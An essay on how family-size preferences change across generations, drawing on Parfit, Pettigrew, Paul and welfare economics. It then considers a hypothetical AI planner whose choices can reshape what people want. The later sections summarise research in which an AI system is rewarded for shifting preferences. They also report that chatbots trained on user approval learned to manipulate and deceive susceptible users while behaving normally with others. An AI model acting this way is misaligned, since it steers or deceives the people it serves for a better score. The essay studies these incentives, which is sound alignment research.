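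Amish and Haredi communities restrict schooling and outside contact partly so that their children will share their values, and most of their children do. Earlier values shaped these institutions more deliberately than in any other case. Swedish parents who wanted their children vaccinated, for example, were not trying to influence how many grandchildren they would have. In Israel, these institutions also depended on taxpayers outside the Haredi community, most of whom had much smaller families.

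## Whose preferences should count when preferences change

Suppose a woman born in 1870 wanted seven children and had them, and her great-granddaughter wants one and has one. Both got what they wanted, but each might think the other's world worse. The great-grandmother might pity an only child, and the great-granddaughter might pity a woman who spent twenty years pregnant or nursing. If a government can influence which kind of world comes next, it has to decide whose view to follow, and it could not find the answer even in a complete history of why families shrank.

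Philosophers have mostly studied this problem within one life, when a person's earlier and later wishes conflict. Some of their answers also apply to successive generations, but others work only if both wishes belong to the same person.

### The wishes of people living at the time

The simplest answer is that only the preferences of people alive at the time should count, since they bear the children and pay for them. On this view, the great-grandmother's generation was right to plan for seven children, her great-granddaughter's is right to plan for one, and neither has to take the other's preferences into account.

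The philosopher Derek Parfit gives this answer some support in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In an example he takes from Thomas Nagel, a young man who values spontaneity and risk expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that the young man cannot rationally give those later values as much weight as his present ones, because he now thinks them worthless. Amish parents could reason the same way about their grandchildren's possible future wishes for small families and smartphones.

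But the young man may also wonder why his present convictions should be more reliable than his later ones. Parfit points out that if this doubt is a reason to respect what he will believe at fifty, it is equally a reason to respect what other people believe, if they are as likely to be right as he is. These people could include some who lived a century ago.

A more practical weakness of counting only present wishes is that it ignores where they came from. If a government limits couples to one child, and their children grow up wanting only one, the limit no longer frustrates anyone. By this standard the policy has become harmless, even though it helped to produce those wishes.

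### Do abandoned wishes still count?

Parfit imagines spending fifty years trying to save Venice and paying into a fund for it, then losing all interest in the city. Some theories hold that what is best for people is what best fulfils their desires over their whole lives. On these theories, if strong desires also count for more the longer they last, he should perhaps go on paying, even though he no longer wants to and never will again. Parfit himself most wanted to be a poet between the ages of 7 and 24, and he thinks most people would find it hard to believe that this desire gave him a reason to write poems after he had lost it.

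Whether a past wish still counts can depend on how it ended. One woman wanted six children because she thought God required it, but she no longer believes in God. Parfit thinks she can ignore the old wish, unless she regards her change of mind as a corruption. Another woman may still think large families are as good as ever but now care more about her work. Her wish for a large family faded without her rejecting it, so she cannot dismiss it as a mistake. If she can ignore it, the only remaining reason is that it is past.

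If past wishes don't count because nobody holds them now, it is hard to explain why future wishes must count, since nobody holds those now either. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a rational person should give equal weight to every part of life. Governments face a similar question when they ignore the dead but plan for the unborn. The obvious reply is that future people will have to live with the results and dead people won't. This reply is good if what matters is how people's lives feel to them, but weaker if fulfilling wishes matters in itself.

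The great-grandmother died still wanting what she had always wanted, and some philosophers think that frustrating such wishes harms the dead. Parfit describes a narrower theory that counts only people's wishes about their own lives. Her wish for seven children of her own came true, and nothing her great-granddaughter does can undo that. The theory is harder to apply to a woman who spent fifty years building a community devoted to large families. If the community broke up after her death, her life's work would have been in vain, and Parfit thinks people can reasonably disagree about whether her life went less well as a result.

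### Weighing earlier and later selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes giving some weight to all of a person's values over time. He had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He knew that he would have less time for his friends, which he would dislike, but he had seen new parents come to value time with their child more. He treats a person as a group of selves at different times and bases decisions on a weighted average of what they value. In a slightly simplified form, the value of an option a is

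V(a) = Σₛ Pₐ(s) × Σᵢ αᵢ Uᵢ(s)

where Pₐ(s) is the probability of outcome s if the person chooses a, Uᵢ(s) is the value that the self at time i places on that outcome, and αᵢ is that self's weight. A future self's values may depend on which option the person chooses.

For example, a woman of 35 with two children is deciding whether to have a third. To keep the sums simple, she is certain what will happen either way. The scores are invented:

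| | Third child | Stop at two | Weight, past ignored | Weight, past included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herself at 20 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Herself at 35 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Herself at 50 | 9 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If she ignores her past self, stopping scores 8 and having a third child scores 6.5. Including her past self with these weights reverses the ranking, with the third child at 7.9 and stopping at 6.4. She would be content either way at 50, so her future satisfaction gives little guidance, and the decision depends mostly on how she sets the weights.

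The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange for people to base decisions partly on what they wanted ten years earlier. Pettigrew disagrees, at least where earlier selves made sacrifices. He starts with Roshni, whose grandmother worked long hours in a manual job to put her own daughter through school, then gave up painting and country walks to teach Roshni. The grandmother, who has since died, hoped Roshni would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to take that hope into account. Pettigrew goes further and argues that people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices are obliged to give some weight to the wishes of whoever made them, including their own past selves.

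This principle gives the great-grandmother a claim if her labour helped to pay for her descendants' education. But her wishes may have conflicted. If she sent her daughters to school to give them better lives, and school led them to want fewer children, her family honoured one of her wishes by partly going against another. The great-granddaughter also has three other great-grandmothers, who may have wanted something else.

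The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to principles of this kind by arguing that nobody may throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. His objection is especially strong here, because nobody asks for their ancestors' sacrifices and repaying them would take years of pregnancy and childcare. Within one life, the woman who once wanted a third child is also the woman who would carry it, whereas across generations one woman has the wish and another would have to carry and raise the child. A person can also remember why she once wanted something and judge whether her reason was good, but a great-granddaughter may know her great-grandmother only from a photograph and a family story.

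### What people would want if they knew more

Perhaps we should count the wishes people would have if they were well informed. This works well where a wish depends on a mistake, such as an overestimate of how many children die. It might settle some of the disagreement between the two women. If the great-grandmother had known that nearly all her children would survive and that a pension would support her, she might have wanted three.

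But people can learn some things only by going through them. L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, compares prospective parents with Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. She doesn't know what it is like to see red until she leaves. Paul argues that people likewise cannot know what having a child of their own will be like for them, so they cannot rationally base a decision to have one, or to remain childless, on what they expect it to be like.

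Having a child can also replace a parent's core preferences. Paul notes that someone may be right, given her current values, to expect to dislike being a parent, and still be glad once the child has changed those values. So fully informing her may change the values by which she judges parenthood. A childless woman cannot report on motherhood, while a mother cannot report neutrally on the childless life she might have had. According to the John Templeton Foundation, Paul and a colleague are surveying expectant parents before and after the birth to see whether they feel they have learned something they could not have learned otherwise.

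Paul thinks it would be bizarre for a woman who has always longed for a child to remain childless because of statistics about other parents. She cites studies in which parents were, on average, no happier than childless people and often less happy, though the results were mixed.

*My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) objects that many people have helped to bring up younger siblings, nieces or nephews, and that parents deciding on a second or third child already know what having a child is like. Paul had already rejected the first point, arguing that looking after other people's children is different in kind. The second point greatly limits how far her argument applies to the demographic transition, since most couples who limited births were already parents. Her argument applies better to the recent fall in first births in Sweden.

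Paul also observes that people have only recently started choosing whether to have children by imagining what it would be like. Before reliable contraception, they often had children without deciding to, and those who did decide often needed an heir or farm labor. The great-grandmother's seven and her great-granddaughter's one may therefore be answers to different questions. A woman can look back after having her first child, but nobody can grow up in both 1880 and 1980 and compare the two.

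### Two policies that both leave people content

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, but this is difficult when the policy also changes those preferences. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, reviewed evidence from economics, anthropology and psychology that how a society organizes its economy appears to shape its members' tastes and values. Suppose one policy supports family farms and leads people to want five children and have them, while another builds cities and universities and leads people to want one and have one. Both populations report the same high satisfaction, so satisfaction can't rank the policies. Asking each population to compare the two ways of life doesn't settle the question either, because each prefers its own.

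The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), agrees that such a direct comparison is not really feasible, and proposes examining the route between the two states instead. A step counts as an improvement if people, judging by their tastes at the time, consider their situation at least as good as it was just before. He assumes that people value what they are used to more highly than they would if they were used to something else. He also assumes that a series of improvements can never lead back to its starting point. From these ideas and some technical conditions, he proves that every state can be ranked, with one state above another if a series of improvements can lead from the other state to it.

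An invented example shows how this could work for family size. A couple gains 1.5 points' worth of time and money for each child fewer they have, after subtracting the pleasure that child would have given them. They also lose points equal to half the square of the difference between their family size and the one they grew up with, so large departures hurt much more than small ones.

| Change in family size | Time and money | Unfamiliarity | Total |
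|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 5 | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| 5 to 3 | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| 3 to 1 | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| 7 to 1 at once | +9 | −18 | −9 |
| 1 to 7 at once | −9 | −18 | −27 |

The great-grandmother would reject a family of one, and her great-granddaughter would reject a family of seven. Yet each generation in between gladly had two fewer children than the one before, and no series of steps that people would welcome leads back from one child to seven, so the one-child society ranks higher.

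Family size fits the theorem's assumptions poorly. The proof requires that people facing the same prices end up with the same habits, whatever tastes they started with. But the Amish trade in the same economy as their neighbours and still have far more children. The proof also requires that people always prefer more of every good, but many couples who want one child would not have a second even if it cost nothing.

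The theorem is also easier to accept for one person than for a family line. Von Weizsäcker assumes as an axiom that people would rather live through a series of improvements than stay where they started, even if they know their tastes will change. That is plausible for someone who enjoys each stage, but no one in the family line, from the great-grandmother to her great-granddaughter, experiences every stage.

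*Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) argues that economists can judge welfare under changing preferences only if people tend to favour what they are used to. If people instead tire of it, a series of changes that each seem like an improvement can lead back to the starting point. Children from crowded homes might grow up to want one child, and those only children, having been lonely, might want five. The research on China's only children suggests that they are more likely to favour the family size they grew up with than to tire of it.

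### When is a change in preferences legitimate?

Even if people welcome every step in a series of changes, they may welcome some of them only because somebody has manipulated them or left them no alternative. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster raised this problem in *Sour Grapes*, which takes its name from the fable of a fox who decides that grapes he cannot have are sour. For a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants, keeping the fox from the grapes does no harm because he doesn't want them, even though the reason he doesn't want them is that he cannot have them.

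Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences, a narrower use of the term than von Weizsäcker's. He distinguishes them from wants that people deliberately adjust, as Stoics and Buddhists try to do. A couple who learn that they cannot have children, and work to build a good life without them, are adjusting their wants deliberately. A couple in a one-bedroom flat who slowly come to feel that they never wanted a second child are more like the fox.

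It is less obvious why the hidden process should matter so much. One defence of Elster is that people who don't know what changed their wishes could not accept or resist it, so the wishes are less their own. But most early wishes form without people knowing the cause. The great-grandmother grew up with no reliable way to prevent births, and may have come to want the seven children she was likely to have anyway. If hidden causes discredit a wish, they may discredit hers as much as her great-granddaughter's.

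Whether people are glad afterwards is no better a test. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has so much that she would not exchange it for a healthier one. Her later gladness would be a poor reason not to wait. A government that persuaded everybody to be content with one child would also pass this test.

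A better approach is to look at what people could do while their preferences were changing. If they could still have had a larger family, and could recognize and challenge what was influencing them, they had some say in the change.

| Cause of the change | Could people still have more children? | Could they recognize the influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Yes, at a higher cost | Partly, and education helped them to question it |
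| Entertainment | Yes | Rarely |
| State limits | Most could not without a penalty | The limit, yes; its effect on their children's wishes, much less |
| Lack of housing | Only if they could pay | The rent, yes; a gradual fall in their wishes, much less |

Schooling is the easiest influence on fertility preferences to defend. Pupils cannot choose whether to attend, but schooling gives them more ways to live and some ability to criticize what their teachers told them. That defence is weaker where schools teach only one view of family life, whether it comes from a ministry or a church.

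The Brazilian soap operas did not take away any choices, and viewers could switch them off, though they had not agreed to be influenced. The influence would be more troubling if the network had intended and concealed it, or if viewers could not find other programmes. It would be less troubling if women who learned of the effect said the stories had merely shown them a life they already had reason to want.

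China's limits do worst, because officials penalized having more children while a generation was growing up. Still, an illegitimate cause does not make the resulting wish worthless. If a woman in Shanghai sincerely wants one child, she is not wrong about her own life just because the state helped cause that wish, and a government that tried to replace it would be interfering a second time. It could more safely remove the remaining obstacles and let people change their minds if they want to.

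Housing comes closest to the fable, although usually nobody intended it to change anyone's wishes. It also allows a test that doesn't require guessing what people are thinking. If a city builds affordable family flats and couples start wanting second children again, their earlier wish to stop at one child was at least partly sour grapes. If they don't, either the wish has other causes or it no longer depends on the housing conditions that produced it.

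### Who will be there to judge?

People who act on their wishes about family size also determine who will exist to hold later wishes. Parfit points out that if a couple conceive a month later than they otherwise would have, a different egg and sperm meet, and they have a different child. Any policy that affects when people marry or conceive therefore changes who is born, and the effect spreads through later generations. He thinks that after about three centuries, everybody in a community could owe their existence to the policy it had chosen. To make this plausible, he asks how many people could truly say they would have been born if railways and cars had never existed.

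The great-granddaughter therefore cannot say that a world of large families would have been worse for her, because she would almost certainly not have been in it. Nor can a seventh child with a life worth living say that its parents harmed it by having more than one child. Parfit calls this the non-identity problem. He illustrates it with a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother was 14 when he was born, and although his early years were hard, he was glad to be alive. Parfit agrees with the politician, because he thinks it would have been better if the mother had waited and given another child a better start, even though her decision was not worse for her son.

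Some moral views hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. On these views, no future person with a life worth living can complain about an earlier generation's family size. Only the wishes of people who would exist either way count, most of whom are already alive. Parfit rejects this view because it would also permit a community to use up its resources, live slightly better for three centuries and leave people much poorer lives for many centuries afterwards. On this view, there would be no objection on behalf of the later people, because they would otherwise never have existed.

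Appealing to rights only partly helps. One could say that the 14-year-old wronged her son by creating someone whose right to a good start nobody could fulfil. But the letter-writer was glad to exist, and Parfit thinks he could waive that right, though people whose lives went worse might not waive theirs.

Parfit thinks it makes no moral difference whether the same people or different people end up better off. He compares two medical programmes. In one, doctors treat pregnant women to prevent a disability in 1,000 children a year. In the other, they advise women to delay conception by two months, so that 1,000 couples a year have a different child without the disability. Only the first programme benefits particular children, but he judges the two equally worthwhile. On this view, the great-granddaughter's existence is no special reason to prefer her world, and the question is which world contains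 better lives.

That comparison is straightforward only when both worlds contain the same number of people, but family size changes the number enormously. If every child survives and half are girls, 1,000 women will have 42,875 great-granddaughters when every woman in each generation has seven children, and 125 when every woman has one. If all of these women are equally content with their families, adding up their satisfaction overwhelmingly favours large families, while averaging it ranks the two outcomes equally. Parfit looked for a principle, which he called Theory X, that would handle such cases, but he did not find one.

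The problem matters much less for views centred on how people treat each other. When Chinese officials put heavy pressure on pregnant women to have abortions, they wronged those women, whoever was or wasn't born as a result. If the great-grandmother wanted to stop at three children, a husband or law that denied her any means of doing so wronged her too.

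## An AI planner told to satisfy present family-size wishes

Imagine that in 1965 a government puts an AI system in charge of planning schools, housing and clinics for the next three generations. Couples in the country want five children on average, and the government tells the planner to help people have as many children as they want. This instruction is clear enough for the couples of 1965, but the schools the planner builds will affect how many children the next generation wants, and the government has not said whose wishes should decide how many schools to build.

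Officials who planned schools and birth limits faced the same question, but they could leave it unanswered. The designers of an AI planner have to answer it, because they must write the goal in a form the system can calculate. The system will look for whatever scores best, including methods nobody had in mind.

### A model in which wishes can change

Engineers usually describe a task like this as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the system, the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another, and a reward function that gives each step a score. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total score. The reward function represents what people want and stays fixed throughout.

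Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. They add a label, θ, for everything about a person that affects how they judge an outcome, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. The rule for what happens next becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability that, after action a, the world moves from state s to s′ and the person moves from θ to θ′. One action can therefore change both the world and the person who judges it. The same event may get one score from the person as they were and a different score from the person they have become, and the model leaves open which score should count.

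In one of their examples, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob scores being left alone at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. After a single exposure, he scores conspiracy theories at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the designers score each step by Bob's opinion at the time, leaving him alone earns a total of 20 over two steps, and showing him conspiracy theories earns 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will show him conspiracy theories.

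The formal treatment of the problem dates from this 2024 paper, but von Weizsäcker had modelled changing tastes in 1971, and AI researchers had already studied systems that could raise their scores by tampering with people's feedback. Later work has tested whether such incentives affect real language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. The chatbots learned to win approval by manipulating and deceiving users. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to target them and behaved normally with everyone else. Other researchers have extended the analysis from one person to whole populations, which is necessary for a planner that serves three generations.

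### Three policies for three generations

Suppose the planner can choose among three policies. Policy A holds back schooling, so every generation keeps wanting five children, and the planner makes sure people can have that many. Policy B expands schooling. The second generation then wants 3.5 children and the third wants two, and each has the number it wants. Policy C also expands schooling but keeps family size at five, for example by making contraception hard to get.

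| | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | wants 5, has 5 | wants 5, has 5 | wants 5, has 5 |
| Policy B | wants 5, has 5 | wants 3.5, has 3.5 | wants 2, has 2 |
| Policy C | wants 5, has 5 | wants 3.5, has 5 | wants 2, has 5 |

The designers measure failure by taking the difference between the number of children each generation has and the number wanted, squaring it, and adding up the three results:

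loss = (n₁ − w)² + (n₂ − w)² + (n₃ − w)²

Here n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of children the three generations have. Squaring makes a gap of three children count nine times as much as a gap of one. The designers still have to choose w. The initial standard uses the first generation's wish throughout, the current standard uses each generation's own wish, and the final standard uses the third generation's.

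| Loss | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| By initial wishes | 0 | 11.25 | 0 |
| By current wishes | 0 | 0 | 11.25 |
| By final wishes | 0 | 11.25 | 27 |

By the initial standard, every family should have five children. Every family does under A and C, so the loss is zero for both. Under B, the second generation has 1.5 children too few and the third has three too few, and squaring and adding these shortfalls gives a loss of 2.25 + 9 = 11.25. Those generations have exactly as many children as they want, but their wishes don't count under this standard.

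By the current standard, A and B both lose nothing, because each generation has the number it wants. C loses 11.25, since the second generation has 1.5 more children than it wants and the third has 3 more. This standard rules out unwanted births, but it gives the planner no reason to prefer a country with schools to one without.

The final standard measures every generation's family size against the number of children the third generation wants. Under A that number is still five, so A loses nothing. Under B it is two, so the first generation had three children too many and the second had 1.5 too many, for a loss of 9 + 2.25 = 11.25. Under C, all three generations had three too many, for a loss of 27. The first generation adds 9 to the loss in both B and C, even though it had the five children it wanted, because its grandchildren want two. The planner can avoid such losses by preventing anyone's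 wishes from changing.

Policy A loses nothing by any of the three standards, so no weighting of them could rank B above A. Averaging the views of all three generations, as Pettigrew proposed for one person's earlier and later selves, would not favor B either, because the generations all agree under A. The objection to A is that the planner kept wishes the same by keeping children out of school, which a score based only on family size does not measure.

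The designers could add schooling to the score, since many parents in 1965 wanted it for their children, but the initial standard would then favour C. The planner would build the schools that the first generation wanted and give its descendants five children each, although the schools had led them to want fewer. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, adapted from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition makes him a poet, and he then hates the life. Satisfying someone's initial wishes can therefore change those wishes, with no limit on how unhappy the person becomes by later standards.

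### Incentives to shape wishes or freeze them

A and B tie under the current standard only if the planner can satisfy every wish equally well. Otherwise, it favours whichever wishes are easiest to satisfy. If there is only enough housing for four children per family, A loses 1 in each generation, or 3 in total, while B loses only 1 because only the first generation goes short. This gives the planner a reason to make people want smaller families. If contraception is so scarce that no family can have fewer than four, A loses nothing. B loses 4.25, because the second generation has half a child too many and the third has two too many, so the planner has a reason to keep people wanting five.

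Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple case with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If people's long-run average satisfaction is higher after the change than the system could make it without the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about. A planner working over three generations plans further ahead than almost any existing AI system.

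The current standard can even override a wish that people hold both before and after the change. In another of the paper's examples, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, they score the two at 25 and 20. They would always rather be left alone, but the system influences them anyway, because influence raises all their scores and 20 is higher than 5. If people with small families simply gave more generous answers in satisfaction surveys, a planner could raise its score by producing more such people.

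The initial standard more often leads the planner to freeze wishes. Policies A and C tie under this standard, but couples who want two children rarely have five unless somebody makes them. The planner can therefore get five children per family in the third generation more easily if people still want five. The final standard gives the planner the most freedom to manipulate. If it follows Policy C and then runs a campaign that persuades the third generation to want five, the final loss drops from 27 to 0, and the unwanted children of the second generation no longer count.

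These calculations assume that a wish for five children applies to everybody's family under all conditions. The couples of 1965 may have had no opinion about how many children their grandchildren should have. Or, like the couple in Becker's model whose tastes stayed the same, they may have wanted a large family only under the old conditions. In that case B would not lose 11.25 by their standard. Carroll and colleagues let the modeller decide what counts as a change in the person and what as a change in the world. A planner that only asked people how many children they wanted would record every changed answer as a changed preference.

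### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for a system whose actions can change people's preferences. They call them notions of alignment, since each is a different idea of what it means for an AI system to act as people want. The first three are the standards used above. The last column applies each one to the planner:

| Notion | Whose wishes count | Effect on the planner |
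|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward (the current standard) | Each generation's own | Favours wishes that are easy to satisfy |
| Final reward | The last generation's | May do anything that the last generation ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The first generation's | Aims for five children throughout |
| Natural shifts reward | Those each generation would have had without the planner | Depends on a guess about what would have happened |
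| Constrained real-time reward | Each generation's own, but the planner must not alter how wishes develop | Can open no school that would change anyone's wishes |
| Myopic reward | The present generation's, for the present only | Overlooks all later effects |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Aims for the designers' number |
| ParetoUD | Every set of wishes that any policy could produce | Can do little or nothing |

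Under simplifying assumptions, existing AI systems resemble some of these. Recommender systems that count clicks as they happen are closest to real-time reward. Chatbots trained on ratings that people give after reading a whole answer are closer to final reward, because an answer can win a good rating by flattering the reader.

Natural shifts reward is meant to let people develop as they would have anyway. If schools would have spread without the planner, wishes would have gone from 5 to 3.5 to 2. By those wishes B loses nothing, while A and C each lose 11.25, so the planner has to choose B. If schools would have stayed scarce, wishes would have remained at 5, and A and C score higher. The planner's choice therefore depends on what would have happened to schools in its absence, which nobody can observe. Natural shifts reward also permits unwanted influence. Without the system, Derek would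 have gone on wanting to be a poet, so by his natural wishes the system should still push him into a life he will hate.

Constrained real-time reward prevents this by forbidding the system to alter how preferences develop. If schools would have spread anyway, the planner chooses B. Otherwise, it has to leave the country without schools, even if parents are asking for them, because schools would change how many children the next generation wants. Carroll and colleagues consider this rule too cautious for most purposes, since tutors and therapists are useful partly because they change people.

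A myopic planner considers only the present generation, so it has no reason to influence later wishes, but it can still do so by accident. If parents in 1965 can afford five children only when the older ones work, the planner will hold back schooling so that the older children can work, and the next generation will go on wanting large families. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it based each choice on how long it expected the viewer's whole session to last. Carroll and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, a system like this will end up acting as if it planned ahead if its developers keep retraining it on its own results.

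Privileged reward depends entirely on the designers' choice. If they feared overpopulation in 1965 and chose two children as the correct number, the best plan would give two to every generation, including the first, which wanted five. The designers could instead choose what people would want if those people knew more, but the designers would have to work out what that is.

The most cautious notion is ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability". It allows a policy only if the policy is at least as good as having no system according to every set of preferences that could arise. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that cannot be made better by one set of preferences without becoming worse by another. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree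 about which career is better, but both think staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

The planner is much more constrained. Suppose that without it every family would have six children in each generation. People who want five would count a loss of 1 per generation, or 3 in total. They would count a loss of at least 9 under a plan that gave the third generation the two children it wanted, so the planner couldn't adopt that plan. It could bring family size down from six to five, because everyone would prefer that. If families would have had five children without the planner, people who want five would object to any change. In four of Carroll and colleagues' five main examples, doing nothing is the best policy that ParetoUD allows.

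Six of the eight notions can therefore lead to unwanted influence, and the other two can leave a system unable to do much good. A cleverer formula might not solve this. Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same scores as Bob's, in which an AI trainer nudges Diana, who is tired, to exercise. She resents the nudges until she has more energy, and then she wants them. Many people would say that the system should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases. A planner could likewise get family-size wishes of 5, 3.5 and 2 by building schools or by putting up posters that shame large families, and Policy B would have the same losses either way.

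### Would retraining the planner help?

Any government that used a planner from 1965 for three generations would survey people every few years and update it. Under Policy C the updates would help a great deal, because a survey of the second generation would show that people wanted 3.5 children, and the planner could stop aiming for five. But people who had grown up without schools under Policy A would still say five, so the updates would change nothing. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob. Once he believes in conspiracy theories, asking him again only confirms that he wants more of them.

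Repeated retraining can also strengthen a mistake. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models people who consult an AI adviser that learns its opinions from them. Each person treats the adviser's answer as independent evidence, though it partly repeats what they told it earlier, so they count their own opinion twice. In the model, the group grows ever more certain of a false answer if the number of users, multiplied by the adviser's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the adviser, is above 1. With 100 users, this happens if both kinds of trust are above 0.1, where 1 means trusting someone else's opinion as much as one's own.

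The evidence from real use is mixed. The range of ideas in people's messages to ChatGPT's underlying models narrowed after the release of some new versions, but in some cases it grew over time. The proof also concerns questions with a right answer, and there is no right number of children to want. It applies better to beliefs that affect how many children people want, such as beliefs about how many die young. If parents overestimated child deaths and the planner learned its figures from them, its advice could perpetuate the mistake.

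Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, studied a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. They mention the demographic transition of an ageing population as one of the slow changes to which values have to adapt. In their model, people's values move towards whatever suits current conditions, while each assistant pulls its user back towards its own, slightly outdated picture of them. In the long run, people's values trail behind conditions by

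lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

where v is the speed at which conditions change, w is how fast people adapt, α is how strongly the assistant pulls and λ is how fast it updates its picture. In the researchers' default settings α and λ are equal, so the assistant doubles the lag. If people's wishes would have trailed conditions by half a child without an assistant, they now trail by a whole child. An assistant that updates five times as fast reduces this to 0.6 of a child. Frequent retraining therefore removes most of the effect but never quite all of it.

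People might not notice the planner's pull on their wishes. The gap between their wishes and the planner's estimate of them depends on how fast conditions change and how fast the planner updates, but not on how strongly it pulls. A planner that held wishes back a great deal could therefore look as accurate in surveys as one that hardly affected them.

Tomašev and colleagues also consider the case where values shape conditions, as when parents who want educated children vote for schools. An assistant that slows changes in values then slows changes in conditions too, which they call "double stagnation". If institutions follow people's values as fast as people adapt to conditions, conditions change at half the speed outside forces alone would produce, or a third with the assistant. This part of the model is the closest to endogenous value change, and it suggests that a planner anchored to old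 family-size wishes could delay both the schools and the wish for fewer children.

The model counts every lag as a loss because it assumes that people do best when their values fit their surroundings. That is a strong assumption to make about family size. It implies that Amish couples' preference for large families is just a lag, though the couples would say they have kept something valuable.

### Could a planner predict what people will want?

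To steer family-size wishes deliberately, a planner would need to know how its policies affect them. Forecasters have a poor record of predicting even births, as in China after the one-child rule ended.

Even present wishes are hard to measure. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked about 400 people to decide which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and repeated some cases over three to five sessions within two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to have settled on a simpler way of deciding, which may be a real change of mind, while others seemed to vary at random. AI models were worse at predicting the answers of less consistent people, and the models' predictions got worse over time.

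A planner would have the same trouble with family size. If it had accepted both the 2001 and the 2006 surveys of western German women as accurate, it would have built larger flats for people whose wishes may hardly have changed.

Poor forecasts make some kinds of influence less likely. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained didn't need a theory of human preferences, because they could try many replies and repeat whatever won approval. A planner working over three generations would see only two generational changes. It could compare districts that got schools at different dates, as researchers did with Brazilian television, but it would learn slowly. It would learn much sooner what raises reported satisfaction in the next survey, so it might learn to influence people's answers long before it could influence their wishes.

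Freezing wishes takes less foresight than changing them, because the planner can try to keep conditions as they are. Even this might fail. A planner that held back schooling in eighteenth-century France would still have seen family sizes fall, because French couples began having fewer children before most of them had schools.

Better forecasts would not settle whose wishes should count. Carroll and colleagues assume the system knows exactly what people want and how each action will change their wants, yet all eight notions still have problems.

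### Why the planner cannot stay neutral

The designers might tell the planner to serve people's wishes without changing them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that no system people interact with can do this, because any design makes some actions easier and others harder. Even asking people about their preferences can affect those preferences, since people often form an answer on the spot and the question's wording influences it.

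The problem is clear for a planner in charge of schools, because building no schools is Policy A. Doing nothing could mean keeping the number of schools at its 1965 level, keeping the number of school places per child the same, or following the education ministry's existing plan. These options would lead to different numbers of educated women by 1990, and so probably to different family-size wishes.

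Three of the eight notions compare the system with what would have happened without it, so they depend on this choice. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is hard to define in practice. In one example, they treat recommending ordinary news as doing nothing and call that choice somewhat arbitrary. The comparison is easier for a system with a narrow task. If an AI assistant only helps couples find flats, researchers can compare couples who use it with couples who don't. They can't do the same for a planner that affects a whole country, because there is no version of that country without the planner.

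The designers can determine the policy by choosing a baseline, before the planner calculates anything. If they tell the planner not to alter how wishes develop, and use the number of schools in 1965 as the baseline, they have chosen Policy A, even if none of them has an opinion about how many children people should want.

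## Proposals for AI systems that serve people whose values change

A planner that runs a country's schools, housing and clinics will influence how many children people want, whatever it does. Its designers therefore need a rule for whose wishes it should serve and how far it may change them. Researchers have proposed several such rules for AI systems in general, and the fertility decline is a useful test case.

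### Updating to current wishes

The simplest proposal is to keep asking people what they want and update the system often. This would have prevented large mistakes during the fertility decline. Brazil's total fertility rate halved between 1970 and 1991, so a planner still using the 1970 rate in 1991 would have planned for twice as many births as there were.

Conditions can also change suddenly, which Tomašev and colleagues simulated by shifting the values that suited people's surroundings. People took longest to adapt when their AI assistants influenced them strongly but updated slowly. The researchers then tried an assistant that reduces its influence when its user's values fit current conditions badly. This worked properly only if the assistant also learned faster. Otherwise it kept an outdated model of the user and pulled them back towards their old values after they had adapted.

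Such an assistant needs a way to determine which values suit current conditions. The simulation uses a formula for this, but for family size somebody would have to decide whether two children or five suited Brazil in 1980.

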